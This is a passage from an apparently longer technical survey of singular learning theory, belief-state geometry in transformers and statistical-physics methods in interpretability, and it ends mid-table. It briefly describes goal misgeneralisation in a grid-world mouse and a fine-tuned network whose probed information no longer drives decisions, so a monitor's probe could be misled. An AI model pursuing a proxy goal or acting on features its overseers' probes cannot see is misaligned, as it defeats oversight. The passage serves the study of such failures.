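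To test this, they ran GPT-J, one of the three models, on a sum with the wrong first number and inserted a helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's entire representation of the number. Using as many general-purpose components as the helix has, chosen only to capture as much variation as possible, raised it by 6.13. The helix did worse than these components on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so the models probably store more about numbers than the helix captures.

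Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add with the clock method, largely because a helix for *a* + *b* appears at the end of the sum. This evidence alone doesn't rule out the pizza method, which also produces a circle for *a* + *b*. They also mention Nikankin and colleagues' rival account, in which language models rely on a collection of rules of thumb instead of a single algorithm.

Models do not always learn waves either. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined models trained on addition from scratch and found that the result depends partly on how text is split into tokens. If a long number takes up several tokens, the model has to add modulo 1,000 to produce each one, and circles appear. If the whole number is one token, whether circles appear depends on the training algorithm.

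*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. The work on small networks had suggested that it might instead add modulo 12, because language models store the months on a circle. The model's addition does use waves, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. The same 28 neurons add months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers.

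When Feucht and colleagues moved the model's internal result from the question about August into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the transferred result was the correct sum in 63% of cases. The model represented the months as a circle but didn't use that circle to do the addition.

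## Singular learning theory

The group arithmetic researchers chose tasks that existing theory already covered. Singular learning theory is a more ambitious use of pure mathematics because it applies algebraic geometry to neural networks whatever their task. Sumio Watanabe developed it for statistical models in general and published a textbook on it in 2009. Timaeus, a nonprofit launched in October 2023, set out to apply it to AI safety. Its head of research, Daniel Murfet, left a tenured position in pure mathematics, according to Resolution, a larger nonprofit that Timaeus's leaders helped found in 2026.

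The central quantity is the learning coefficient, which measures how complex a network's solution is. Researchers can estimate it without knowing how the network works, whereas the progress measures for grokking required knowing which waves to look for.

### Why neural networks are singular

In a straight-line model, *y = ax + b*, any change to *a* or *b* gives a different line. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and a small step in any direction changes those predictions in proportion to its size, and singular otherwise.

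Neural networks are singular. Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, *a* and *b*, and outputs *abx* for an input *x*. Setting *a* = 2 and *b* = 3 gives 6*x*, and so does *a* = 1 and *b* = 6. If the right answer is always zero, one parameter has to be zero and the other can be anything. On a graph of *a* against *b*, these settings form two lines that cross at the origin. The crossing is a singularity, a point where a shape stops being smooth.

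Larger networks have much more of this freedom. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights make no difference. Classical statistics measures a model's complexity by counting its parameters, which is misleading when so many of them can change without any effect.

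### Measuring complexity by volume

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, explain the coefficient in terms of volume. Take a parameter setting *w\** whose loss is the lowest in its neighbourhood, and let *V(ε)* be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within *ε* of that minimum. As *ε* shrinks towards zero,

*V(ε) ≈ c ε*<sup>*λ*</sup> *(−log ε)*<sup>*m*−1</sup>

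where *λ* is the learning coefficient, *c* is a constant and *m* is a whole number that matters less. When *m* is 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is simply proportional to *ε*<sup>*λ*</sup>.

With a single parameter, the volume is a length. If the loss exceeds its minimum by *w*², it is within *ε* of the minimum when *w* lies between −√*ε* and √*ε*. This interval has length 2*ε*<sup>1/2</sup>, so *λ* = 1/2. If the excess is *w*⁴ instead, the length is 2*ε*<sup>1/4</sup> and *λ* = 1/4.

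| Tolerance *ε* | Length where *w*² is below *ε* | Length where *w*⁴ is below *ε* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

The valley of *w*⁴ has a flatter bottom, so more of it remains as the tolerance shrinks. We can also read *λ* as the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an error that is already small, which is half a bit for *w*².

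A regular model with *d* parameters has *λ* = *d*/2, but a singular model with the same number of parameters can have a much lower *λ*. For example, the network *f*(*x*) = *abx* has two parameters, *a* and *b*. When the correct output is always zero, its loss is proportional to *a*²*b*², and *λ* = 1/2, the same as for a regular model with one parameter.

Finding *λ* is harder when many parameters interact, but algebraic geometry provides a method. In 1964, Heisuke Hironaka proved that a suitable change of coordinates can simplify any singularity of this kind, turning the function into a product of powers near each point. For example, if the loss is a simple bowl, *w*<sub>1</sub>² + *w*<sub>2</sub>², substituting *w*<sub>1</sub> = *u* and *w*<sub>2</sub> = *uv* gives *u*²(1 + *v*²), and areas in the new coordinates pick up a factor of |*u*|. *λ* is the power of *u* in the area factor plus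 1, divided by the power of *u* in the loss. This gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which matches *d*/2 for two parameters.

Watanabe was the first to use Hironaka's theorem in learning theory. This is a clear example of content transfer, and few people trained in machine learning would have known the theorem.

### When a simpler solution wins

The coefficient matters because of what it implies about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with some probability on every parameter setting and multiplies each by *e*<sup>−*nL*</sup>, where *n* is the number of samples seen and *L* is the setting's average loss on them. To compare whole regions of settings, researchers add up the weight in each and take minus its logarithm, which they call the free energy, a term from physics. The region with the lowest free energy has the most probability. Watanabe proved that, for large *n*,

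*F ≈ nL + λ log n*

where *L* is now the loss at the region's best setting. The second term comes from the volume formula. After *n* samples, only settings within about 1/*n* of the minimum keep much weight. Their volume is roughly *n*<sup>−*λ*</sup>, and minus the logarithm of that is *λ* log *n*.

Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another but a *λ* that is 5 lower. The free energies are equal when

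*0.001 n = 5 log n*

which happens at about 54,500 samples. With fewer samples, the learner prefers the simpler solution even though it is less accurate. The switch is sudden, because probability depends exponentially on free energy. At 50,000 samples the simpler solution is about 60 times as probable as its rival, and at 60,000 the more accurate one is about 150 times as probable. Physicists call such an abrupt change a phase transition.

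### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can calculate *λ* exactly for a large transformer. Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing the trained network slightly and measuring how much the loss rises on average:

*λ̂ = nβ (average loss nearby − loss at w\*)*

Here *β* is 1/log *n*. The nearby settings *w* have probability proportional to *e*<sup>−*nβL(w)*</sup>, with an extra penalty for moving far from *w\**. The one-parameter examples provide a check when this penalty is negligible. If the loss is *w*², its average is 1/(2*nβ*), so the estimate is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, its average is 1/(4*nβ*), so the estimate is 1/4.

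A program generates the settings by starting at the trained parameters and taking many small steps. Each step moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the loss on a random batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls them slightly back towards the start. This method, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes about as much computation per step as ordinary training.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimation method on deep linear networks, which leave out the non-linear function between layers. Mathematicians have worked out the exact coefficients for these networks, and the estimates matched them closely for networks of up to 100 million parameters. Lau and colleagues also trained an image classifier with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of the previous update) gave lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. Most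 of the training losses had fallen to nearly zero, so the loss alone would not have shown the difference.

### Stages in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate throughout training. They marked a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the network between the boundaries. Their language model had two layers and about 3 million parameters.

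| Training steps | What they found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use their position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | The first part of an induction circuit formed |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | The rest of the circuit formed |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

An induction circuit continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already occurred, the circuit predicts "Lovelace" after the next "Ada".

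A second transformer, with about 50,000 parameters, was trained to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It did not use the examples for the first 1,000 training steps but had learned to use them by step 40,000. From then until step 320,000, it improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones.

Similar boundaries appeared when Hoogland and colleagues repeated the training from different random starts. Measures of ordinary curvature did not show clear boundaries in the second transformer, so the geometry of flat directions provided information that curvature did not. But they searched for changes after drawing the boundaries, using measures specific to each task, which made it easier to find changes that matched. They describe the two models as case studies and don't claim that the change in complexity caused the new behaviour.

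The complexity estimate also fell during some stages, including the one in which the induction circuit began to form. In the theory's typical transition, loss falls and complexity rises. A fall in *λ* at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is still missing.

### From attention heads to training data

A single coefficient for the whole network can't show which part changed, so researchers at Timaeus held most of the parameters fixed and sampled only those of one component, such as an attention head. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting refined coefficients showed heads taking on different roles during training.

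Refined coefficients led to susceptibilities. In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a system responds to an outside influence, such as how much a magnetic field magnetises a metal. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, define one for each combination of a network component and a token in its context:

*χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)*

where *φ* is how much the loss rises when only that component's parameters vary, *ℓ* is the loss on that token, *L* is the average loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled parameter settings. It estimates how the component would respond if the token had slightly more weight in the training data. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect similar sequences to have similar susceptibilities, so that researchers can group them.

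If *χ* is the whole table of susceptibilities, a small change *dh* in the data shifts the network's measured structure by *dμ* = *χ dh*. Wang and Murfet then solved this equation for the smallest *dh* that would produce a particular change in structure.

In a language model with 3 million parameters, one of the main patterns in the table linked a group of tokens to the induction circuit. Giving those tokens more weight from the start made the circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it. Someone who already knew what the circuit does might have guessed that repeated text would help, so a second experiment is more informative.

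In that experiment, small transformers had to classify strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Two methods worked perfectly on the training data: checking that every bracket closes properly, and only comparing the number of opening and closing brackets. They give different answers for a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each but in the wrong order. When losses are equal, a Bayesian learner favors the solution with the lower *λ*. Wang and Murfet reweighted the data to raise the *λ* of the method they didn't want, and the share of networks that learned each method shifted.

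This is better evidence than a curve that happens to level off at the right time, because the researchers used the theory to choose an intervention and the networks changed as it predicted. This work is also the most relevant to safety, because two models can perform equally well in training and behave differently later, and developers want to influence which one they get.

### Compressing models of up to 6.9 billion parameters

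A network with many unimportant directions should tolerate less precise parameters, so a model with a low *λ* should be easier to compress. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues tested this in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) on public language models from the Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every parameter to the nearest of a fixed number of values, reducing that number until the loss had risen by 0.5.

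Models with higher estimates needed more values. The relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training, with an *R*² of at least 0.98, a strong fit for two measurements with so little in common. However, the fit leaves out some points, and Urdshals and colleagues dropped the last part of each training run because the original runs seemed unstable.

Training time is also a confounder. The estimate of *λ* rises during training, and so does the number of values the model needs. When Urdshals and colleagues plotted that number against the training step instead of *λ*, the curves looked similar. Almost anything that grows steadily during training would have correlated with compressibility, so the police-chief question from the reasoning experiments applies here too. A stronger test would compare models at the same step, trained in ways that should give them different complexity.

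Other kinds of compression gave weaker results. When large parameter matrices were replaced with products of smaller ones, the relationship mostly held but flattened out late in the training of the largest model. Removing attention heads at random gave curves too irregular to use.

The largest model in any of these experiments is Pythia-6.9B, and a single estimate for it took about three and a half hours on one high-end graphics card. Work on reinforcement learning in language models uses smaller models. Timaeus's public list of models in July 2026 included some with up to a billion parameters. The most capable AI systems are much larger than any of these models.

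### A mouse that looks in the wrong corner

Watanabe's formula is about predicting data. Elliott and colleagues proved a version for reinforcement learning that replaces loss with regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's average reward and the best possible average reward. Their main theorem assumes that no run can earn more than the best average reward from its starting point. This holds when actions have fixed results, as in many games, but often fails when results depend on chance.

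Their experiment used a network that moves a mouse around an 11 × 11 grid to find cheese. In the main set of runs, the cheese was in the top-left corner 40% of the time and in a random position otherwise. With only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, they could calculate the regret exactly. Training usually went through three phases, and 25 runs gave these average estimates of *λ*:

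| What the mouse does | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Regret fell at each transition while estimated complexity rose, as the theory predicts. Elliott and colleagues chose these conditions because they made two transitions most likely. Under some other conditions, the mouse never went through the middle phase. The complexity estimate drifted down during the last phase in every run, although behaviour hardly changed.

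The middle phase illustrates a safety problem called goal misgeneralisation. If training had stopped there, the mouse would have looked competent whenever the cheese was in the corner, but it would have been pursuing the corner rather than the cheese. Elliott and colleagues argue that a simpler policy with the wrong goal can beat the intended one if its *λ* is lower by more than (*n*/log *n*) times the difference in regret. To use that inequality as a warning, a developer would first have to find both policies and measure their complexity.

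### Who did the mathematics and who did the engineering

The compression paper lists each person's contribution. Edmund Lau, formerly of the University of Melbourne's school of mathematics and statistics and by then at the UK AI Security Institute, developed the theory. Einar Urdshals built, ran and analysed the compression experiments. Stan van Wingerden ran the first searches for workable settings and managed the computing infrastructure, and Jesse Hoogland helped with the code and analysis. Murfet led the project and contributed to the theory.

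The division of labor was similar in the study of developmental stages. Murfet had the idea of using the coefficient to divide training into stages. Hoogland and George Wang each led the coding and experiments for one of the two transformers. Susan Wei, a statistician at Monash University, advised on the assumptions behind the estimates.

The algebraic geometry was therefore essential, but the work also required several people who could train transformers and keep a sampler stable. These papers don't list degrees, so some of the engineers may also have come from mathematics or physics. A pure mathematician hoping to contribute in the same way would probably need these engineering skills or colleagues who have them.

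### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argued that the theory explains much less about why networks generalise to new data than its supporters suggested. Skalse accepted Watanabe's theorems but objected that *λ* measures how hard a solution is to specify within a particular model, which needn't match what people mean by a simple explanation.

Skalse's example was a 15-parameter model that fits curves of up to the fourth degree. Its parameters are arranged so that a less plausible curve has a lower *λ* than a more plausible one. The model satisfies the theory's conditions, yet a Bayesian learner would tend to choose the less plausible curve. Some property specific to neural networks must therefore make their low-*λ* solutions sensible, and the theory doesn't identify that property.

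Skalse also objected to the reliance on unlimited data. Older learning theory already shows that a wide class of methods generalise well with enough data, including any that minimises training error over a set of functions of limited flexibility. The real puzzle is why networks generalise so well with limited data.

In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, but agreed that it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise so well on natural data. Skalse replied that this was "basically exactly" the criticism. Murfet also conceded that some introductory posts had given readers an exaggerated idea of what the theory showed.

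Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the theory does give a precise result about generalisation. For a Bayesian learner, the expected excess loss on new data is approximately *λ*/*n*. With a million parameters and a million samples, a regular model would have an excess loss of 0.5, while a singular one with *λ* = 1,000 would have only 0.001. This answers the first of Murfet's questions well, but it doesn't explain why *λ* should be low for photographs or English text.

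Another commenter offered a partial answer. If a network with three neurons could have produced the data, a network with four has one more than it needs, and this extra freedom lowers *λ*. Networks would then learn simple data more easily than complex data, if "simple" means "produced by a small network". Skalse thought this came close to assuming the conclusion.

Skalse seems to have been right about generalisation. But both sides expected the theory to help explain sudden changes during training, and later experiments have mostly studied those changes. Skalse's criticism still applies to the argument about reinforcement learning, because the theory doesn't guarantee that the policy with the wrong goal will have the lower *λ*, so Elliott and colleagues had to measure *λ* in the grid world.

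### Does training behave like Bayesian learning?

Watanabe's formula describes a Bayesian learner, which weighs every parameter setting at once. Ordinary training adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce the loss, so it may never reach a solution that a Bayesian learner would favor. Wang and Murfet call the match between Bayesian learning and ordinary training "a hypothesis rather than a theorem", and Elliott and colleagues describe the exact relationship as an open problem.

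Some evidence suggests that Bayesian learning and ordinary training match. Hoogland and colleagues describe a 2023 study of very small networks in which both switched abruptly between ways of encoding the data, and the estimated *λ* changed suddenly when they did. The results of the mouse and bracket experiments also matched the Bayesian theory's predictions.

Grokking is harder to reconcile with singular learning theory. The networks that learned to add modulo 113 were trained on the same sums throughout, so the number of examples, *n*, never changed, and a Bayesian learner would have assigned each solution the same probability throughout. Yet the networks switched from memorising to the wave method. One commenter on Skalse's post argued that this task shows how different training and Bayesian learning can be, because networks trained on it sometimes never stop memorising. Skalse replied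 that a Bayesian learner would also arrive at the memorised solution occasionally, and that someone would have to compare how often each does so.

Researchers often work around this problem by treating each training step as if it brought new data. This is reasonable for a language model that rarely sees the same text twice, but it is still an analogy.

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob raises a separate problem, which is that the formula is exact only as *n* goes to infinity. In a network with very many parameters, the error at any realistic *n* could be enormous. The formula also depends on the singularity being exact. Suppose the loss is *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*². Very close to *w* = 0 the *w*² term is larger, so the true *λ* is 1/2. But at any tolerance well above one hundred-millionth, the *w*⁴ term is larger and the valley looks as if *λ* were 1/4. A learner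 would need far more than a hundred million samples before the true value mattered.

### Why sampling works better than it should

The theorems that justify the sampling method require long runs with gradually shrinking steps, and they assume technical conditions that some neural networks don't meet. For the Pythia models, Urdshals and colleagues used four runs of only 100 or 200 steps. They also had to abandon the one value of *β* that the theory supports, because it made the estimates unstable. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) also reports that the sampler needed tuning to stay stable.

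The resulting numbers can't be taken literally. For models with millions to billions of parameters, the estimates were in the hundreds. Urdshals and colleagues derive a formula in which each parameter needs about (*λ*/*d*) log<sub>2</sub>(1/*ε*) bits. With *λ* = 500, *d* = 6.9 billion and *ε* = 0.5, that is less than a ten-millionth of a bit, while rounding each parameter to one of two values takes one bit. The formula is meant for small tolerances, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. Urdshals and colleagues list the unrealistic values as a serious problem.

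The estimates may still be useful for comparisons. If the same settings produce roughly the same bias throughout a training run, the curve can have the right shape even when its values are wrong. Urdshals and colleagues compare checkpoints of a single model for this reason, and say that the steady bias is a working assumption.

Vaintrob's objection suggests another possible reason. A sampler measures how the loss behaves at the scale of the disturbance rather than in the limit as *ε* goes to zero, and this is arguably closer to what affects a real network. For *w*⁴ + 0.0001*w*², it would give about 1/4, which is more informative in practice even though it is theoretically wrong. Murfet and a co-author have proved that *β* determines how much fine detail the sampler can detect, but Urdshals and colleagues say that researchers don't yet fully understand the effect.

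Exact values for more models would help calibrate the method. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) shows how to calculate local learning coefficients for any polynomial in two variables. It also notes that without a known value to compare against, it is hard to tell whether a sampler has run long enough.

### What the theory has done for safety so far

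*Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) compares AI to early steam engines, which people built before they had the science to prevent disasters, and describes uses for the theory in interpretability and alignment. So far, researchers have detected stages of development in small transformers, tracked complexity in mid-sized language models, and influenced which of two methods a small network learns. None of these experiments found a dangerous tendency in a model that people use, or made such a model safer.

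Funders are nevertheless funding singular learning theory. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that the leaders of Timaeus and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute launched a joint organisation called Sequent in June 2026. The organisation is now called Resolution, and its main grant is USD160 million from Coefficient Giving, according to its *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Singular learning theory is only one of several approaches Resolution supports.

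Resolution says that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how developers train the largest models. It expects singular learning theory to show at most when and where to intervene in training, and is looking to other research to determine what behaviour to aim for.

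## Belief geometry and statistical physics in interpretability

Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes, gives a definite prediction of what a network represents, something the learning coefficient doesn't reveal. Researchers have confirmed this prediction in small transformers. Other physicists hope to describe networks with mean-field theory and renormalisation, which statistical physics uses for systems with too many parts to track individually. Most of this work is still at the proposal stage.

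### Guessing a hidden state

A hidden Markov process has internal states that an observer can't see. At each step it emits a visible symbol and may change state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

Suppose a device has a hidden switch. When the switch is on, the device prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. When it is off, the probabilities are reversed. After each symbol, the switch flips with probability 0.1. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the symbols starts by giving "on" and "off" a probability of 0.5 each.

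The device prints 1. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would print 1, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for on and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for off. Dividing both by their total, 0.5, gives 0.8 and 0.2. The switch may have flipped since then, so the probability that it is on is now 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Another 1 would raise this to 0.84, and a 0 would lower it to 0.43.

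For any number of states, let *η* be the list of probabilities, called the belief state, and let *T*<sup>(*x*)</sup> be the table of probabilities of emitting symbol *x* while moving from each state to each other state. The new belief is

*η′ = ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup> */ (sum of the entries of ηT*<sup>(*x*)</sup>*)*

A belief over two states is a single number, or a point on a line. A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each symbol the observer sees maps the whole triangle into a smaller region, and the next symbol does the same to the result. The beliefs an observer can reach may therefore form a fractal, with copies nested within copies.

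### Finding the fractal in a transformer

According to computational mechanics, an ideal predictor must distinguish two histories whenever they imply different futures. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a transformer trained to predict the next token should do the same, and so should represent beliefs about the hidden states of the process that generates its data.

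Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. The process keeps its state 90% of the time. Each state has its own letter, which it emits 85% of the time. The possible beliefs form a fractal, which the team could calculate before looking inside any network.

They trained a transformer with four layers and 64 activations per position on strings of these letters. For every possible input, they calculated the ideal belief *b*, recorded the activations *a* at the end of the network, and fitted *b ≈ Wa + c* by ordinary linear regression. The fitted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of 0.0003 to 0.0004, so the fitted probabilities were typically off by about two percentage points.

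A regression might find almost any shape in 64 numbers, so the controls matter. The fractal was absent at the start of training and appeared gradually. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When the team shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal but broke its connection to the text, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

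A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but a good predictor has to remember the first bit to get the third right. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between ideal beliefs (*R*² of 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31). The network had therefore kept information that made no difference to the next token. This information was spread over several layers, and no single layer contained all of it.

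The fractal is less surprising than it looks, because it follows from Bayes' rule and will appear in any system that stores the three probabilities linearly. The main finding is that the network stores them this way, although it didn't have to. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-picked parameters that solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

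This is a better example of content transfer than the theories of scaling exponents, because the prediction came before the measurement. But machine-learning researchers had already found, without this theory, that a transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello represents the state of the board. Physics contributed the exact shape to look for and a reason to expect it. The people involved also had mixed training. Shai and Paul Riechers founded the research organisation Simplex to develop the approach. Riechers has a doctorate in theoretical physics, according to Simplex. Shai has a doctorate from Caltech, which led to a decade of research in neuroscience, according to MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai*.

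### Reading a belief and changing it

The 2024 paper didn't test whether the network uses the beliefs. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) tested this on the same network by altering its activations as if its belief had changed, then checking whether its predictions changed to match.

| How they chose the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error in predictions after changing it |
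|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Directly, by their effect on predictions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression read the beliefs most accurately, but the network barely responded to changes along the directions regression found, which were almost at right angles to the ones the network used.

The reason is in the formula for the weight that a regression gives to each independent direction,

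*w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)*

where *n* is the number of examples and *λ* is the strength of the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another has a variance of 0.000001 and a covariance of 0.00001. Ordinary regression gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 10. If *λ/n* is 0.01, the weights become 0.495 and 0.001. The second direction may contain real information about the belief, but the activations vary so little along it that the rest of the network can ignore it.

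The original conclusion that the network represents beliefs and uses them still holds. But the original method identified the wrong directions, and nothing in computational mechanics would have revealed the mistake. The penalty is a standard statistical technique from 1970, and the test is related to the ablations that machine-learning researchers run routinely. Emneby and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed how Llama-2-7B, a language model, represents people's birth years. Changes along the direction found by ordinary regression had no effect.

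### Attention, mixtures and separate factors

Bayesian updating processes symbols one at a time, whereas attention sums information from all earlier positions at once. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out the best approximation to a Bayesian belief that such a sum can produce. The approximate beliefs form a different shape from the exact ones, and the researchers found that shape in the network after its first attention layer. Simplex describes the match as good but not perfect. Piotrowski discovered the attention algorithm and ran most of the experiments, while Riechers led the mathematics, a division of labour much like that in singular learning theory.

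Simplex's other work from 2025 covers text from many sources. Suppose a network is trained on sequences of flips from 29 coins, whose chances of heads run evenly from 1/30 to 29/30, and then tested on the fair one. Before the first flip, it gives heads a probability of one half, so its loss is 1 bit. After one head, coins that favour heads look more likely, so an ideal predictor raises the probability to 0.66 and its expected loss on the next flip rises to 1.07 bits. The loss falls again with more flips, and Simplex found the same rise and fall in trained networks. A third line of work used processes that would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states but only a few states of a more general, quantum-like kind, and found that the networks represented the smaller version.

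In Ray, Riechers and Shai's *The Geometry of Nonergodic Composition*, a transformer had to infer both which of two Mess3 processes had produced a sequence and that process's hidden state. A linear map recovered the combined beliefs with an *R*² of about 0.985. The same procedure gave an *R*² of 0.45 on an untrained network, a useful baseline because even random layers preserve a good deal of information about the input.

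Scale is a more serious obstacle, because a belief about every combination of states of *N* independent three-state processes needs 3<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 dimensions, and natural language must have a great many hidden variables. Tracking each process separately needs only 2*N*. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five such processes at once and combined their outputs into single tokens, so nothing in the data showed that there were five. Tracking every combination would have required 242 dimensions, and tracking the processes separately would have required 10. Nearly all the variation in the trained network's activations fitted into 11 dimensions, and larger networks with ample room for 242 gave similar results.

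Even when random noise made separate tracking inaccurate, the networks learned it first and used more dimensions only later, if at all. That gives some hope that researchers could study a large model in pieces. But this kind of shortcut could also make a model miss connections between things it tracks separately.

Computational mechanics describes how an ideal predictor handles the kind of data it was designed for. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that the theory makes no prediction about sequences unlike those in training. Simplex expects behaviour on unfamiliar data to depend on the network's architecture as well. This is a considerable gap for safety, because developers worry most about what a model will do in situations that training didn't cover.

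### Belief states in natural language

Nobody knows the hidden states of English, so researchers can't calculate the right shape in advance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the activations of Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Levinson grouped related features and found 13 groups whose activity seemed to fill such a shape.

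A group of features can form a triangle by accident, so Levinson tested whether position inside the triangle predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed on at least one of two sets of examples, compared with none of three groups assembled at random. But three controls is a small number, and if the five passes were distributed at random among all 16 groups, all three controls would still fail about 29% of the time.

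One of the five also scored highest when Levinson pushed the model's activations towards a corner and checked whether the text changed to match. Its corners seemed to correspond to first, second and third person, but another model couldn't reliably recognise text from the second-person corner. Levinson, whose work Simplex supported, calls the findings preliminary.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) took the opposite approach and added a hidden state to text. A language model wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one changed over time by moving to a neighbour. A small transformer trained on the text identified the active direction 58% of the time, against 76% for an ideal observer that knew how the text was made.

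A linear map recovered the ideal beliefs with an *R*² of 0.49, but it reached 0.41 on a control network trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring. Most of the score came from recognising the eight directions, and only the difference of 0.08 reflected information about how the hidden state moves. Jerpelea also acknowledges that finding a structure planted in text doesn't prove that natural text has it.

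Evidence from existing language models is mixed. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sequences from 75 hidden Markov processes. The models' predictions approached the ideal as the sequences grew longer, but no single algorithm explained them all. Later layers bypassed some information that was present in earlier ones. A very small transformer trained on one process predicted from the last few symbols rather than updating a belief step by step.

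Balcells and colleagues (2026) had a more favourable result. They found that open language models build the predicted geometry from a sequence in the prompt and use it, according to *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). But these sequences came from artificial processes, and it is still unknown which beliefs a model forms when it reads a novel or an email.

Li and colleagues also trained small networks to predict and then to choose actions. After they fine-tuned one network on example answers, a linear map still recovered 98% as much of one kind of information as before, but the network's decisions were only 15% as sensitive to it. A safety team that monitored this information with a probe could be reading something that no longer affected the model's behaviour.

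### Mean-field theory and coarse-graining

Computational mechanics starts from the data, while statistical physics starts from the parts of a system. In a magnet, each atom pushes its neighbours to point the same way as itself, so an exact description has to treat all of them together. Mean-field theory replaces the neighbours with their average. If *m* is the average alignment, the simplest version requires

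*m = tanh(m T*<sub>c</sub> */ T)*

where *T* is the temperature, *T*<sub>c</sub> is the temperature at which the magnetism disappears, and tanh is an S-shaped function that never exceeds 1. At half of *T*<sub>c</sub>, the equation gives *m* = 0.96. Above *T*<sub>c</sub>, its only solution is zero. One equation has replaced an enormous number.

In a very wide layer of a neural network, each neuron contributes little to the total. The average of 10,000 independent neurons varies only 1% as much as a single neuron, so theorists can often treat it as fixed. Such averages have helped them solve the simplified models behind some theories of scaling laws. But averaging may remove what interpretability researchers want to see, such as a few neurons that respond to deception.

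Coarse-graining is a more selective way to discard detail. For example, a row of 81 cells, each independently 1 or 0, can be shortened by replacing each group of three neighbours with its majority value. This leaves 27 cells, and repeating it leaves 9, then 3, then 1. If each cell is 1 with probability *p*, a group of three has a majority of ones with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

| Cells left | Start at 0.40 | Start at 0.50 | Start at 0.60 |
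|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
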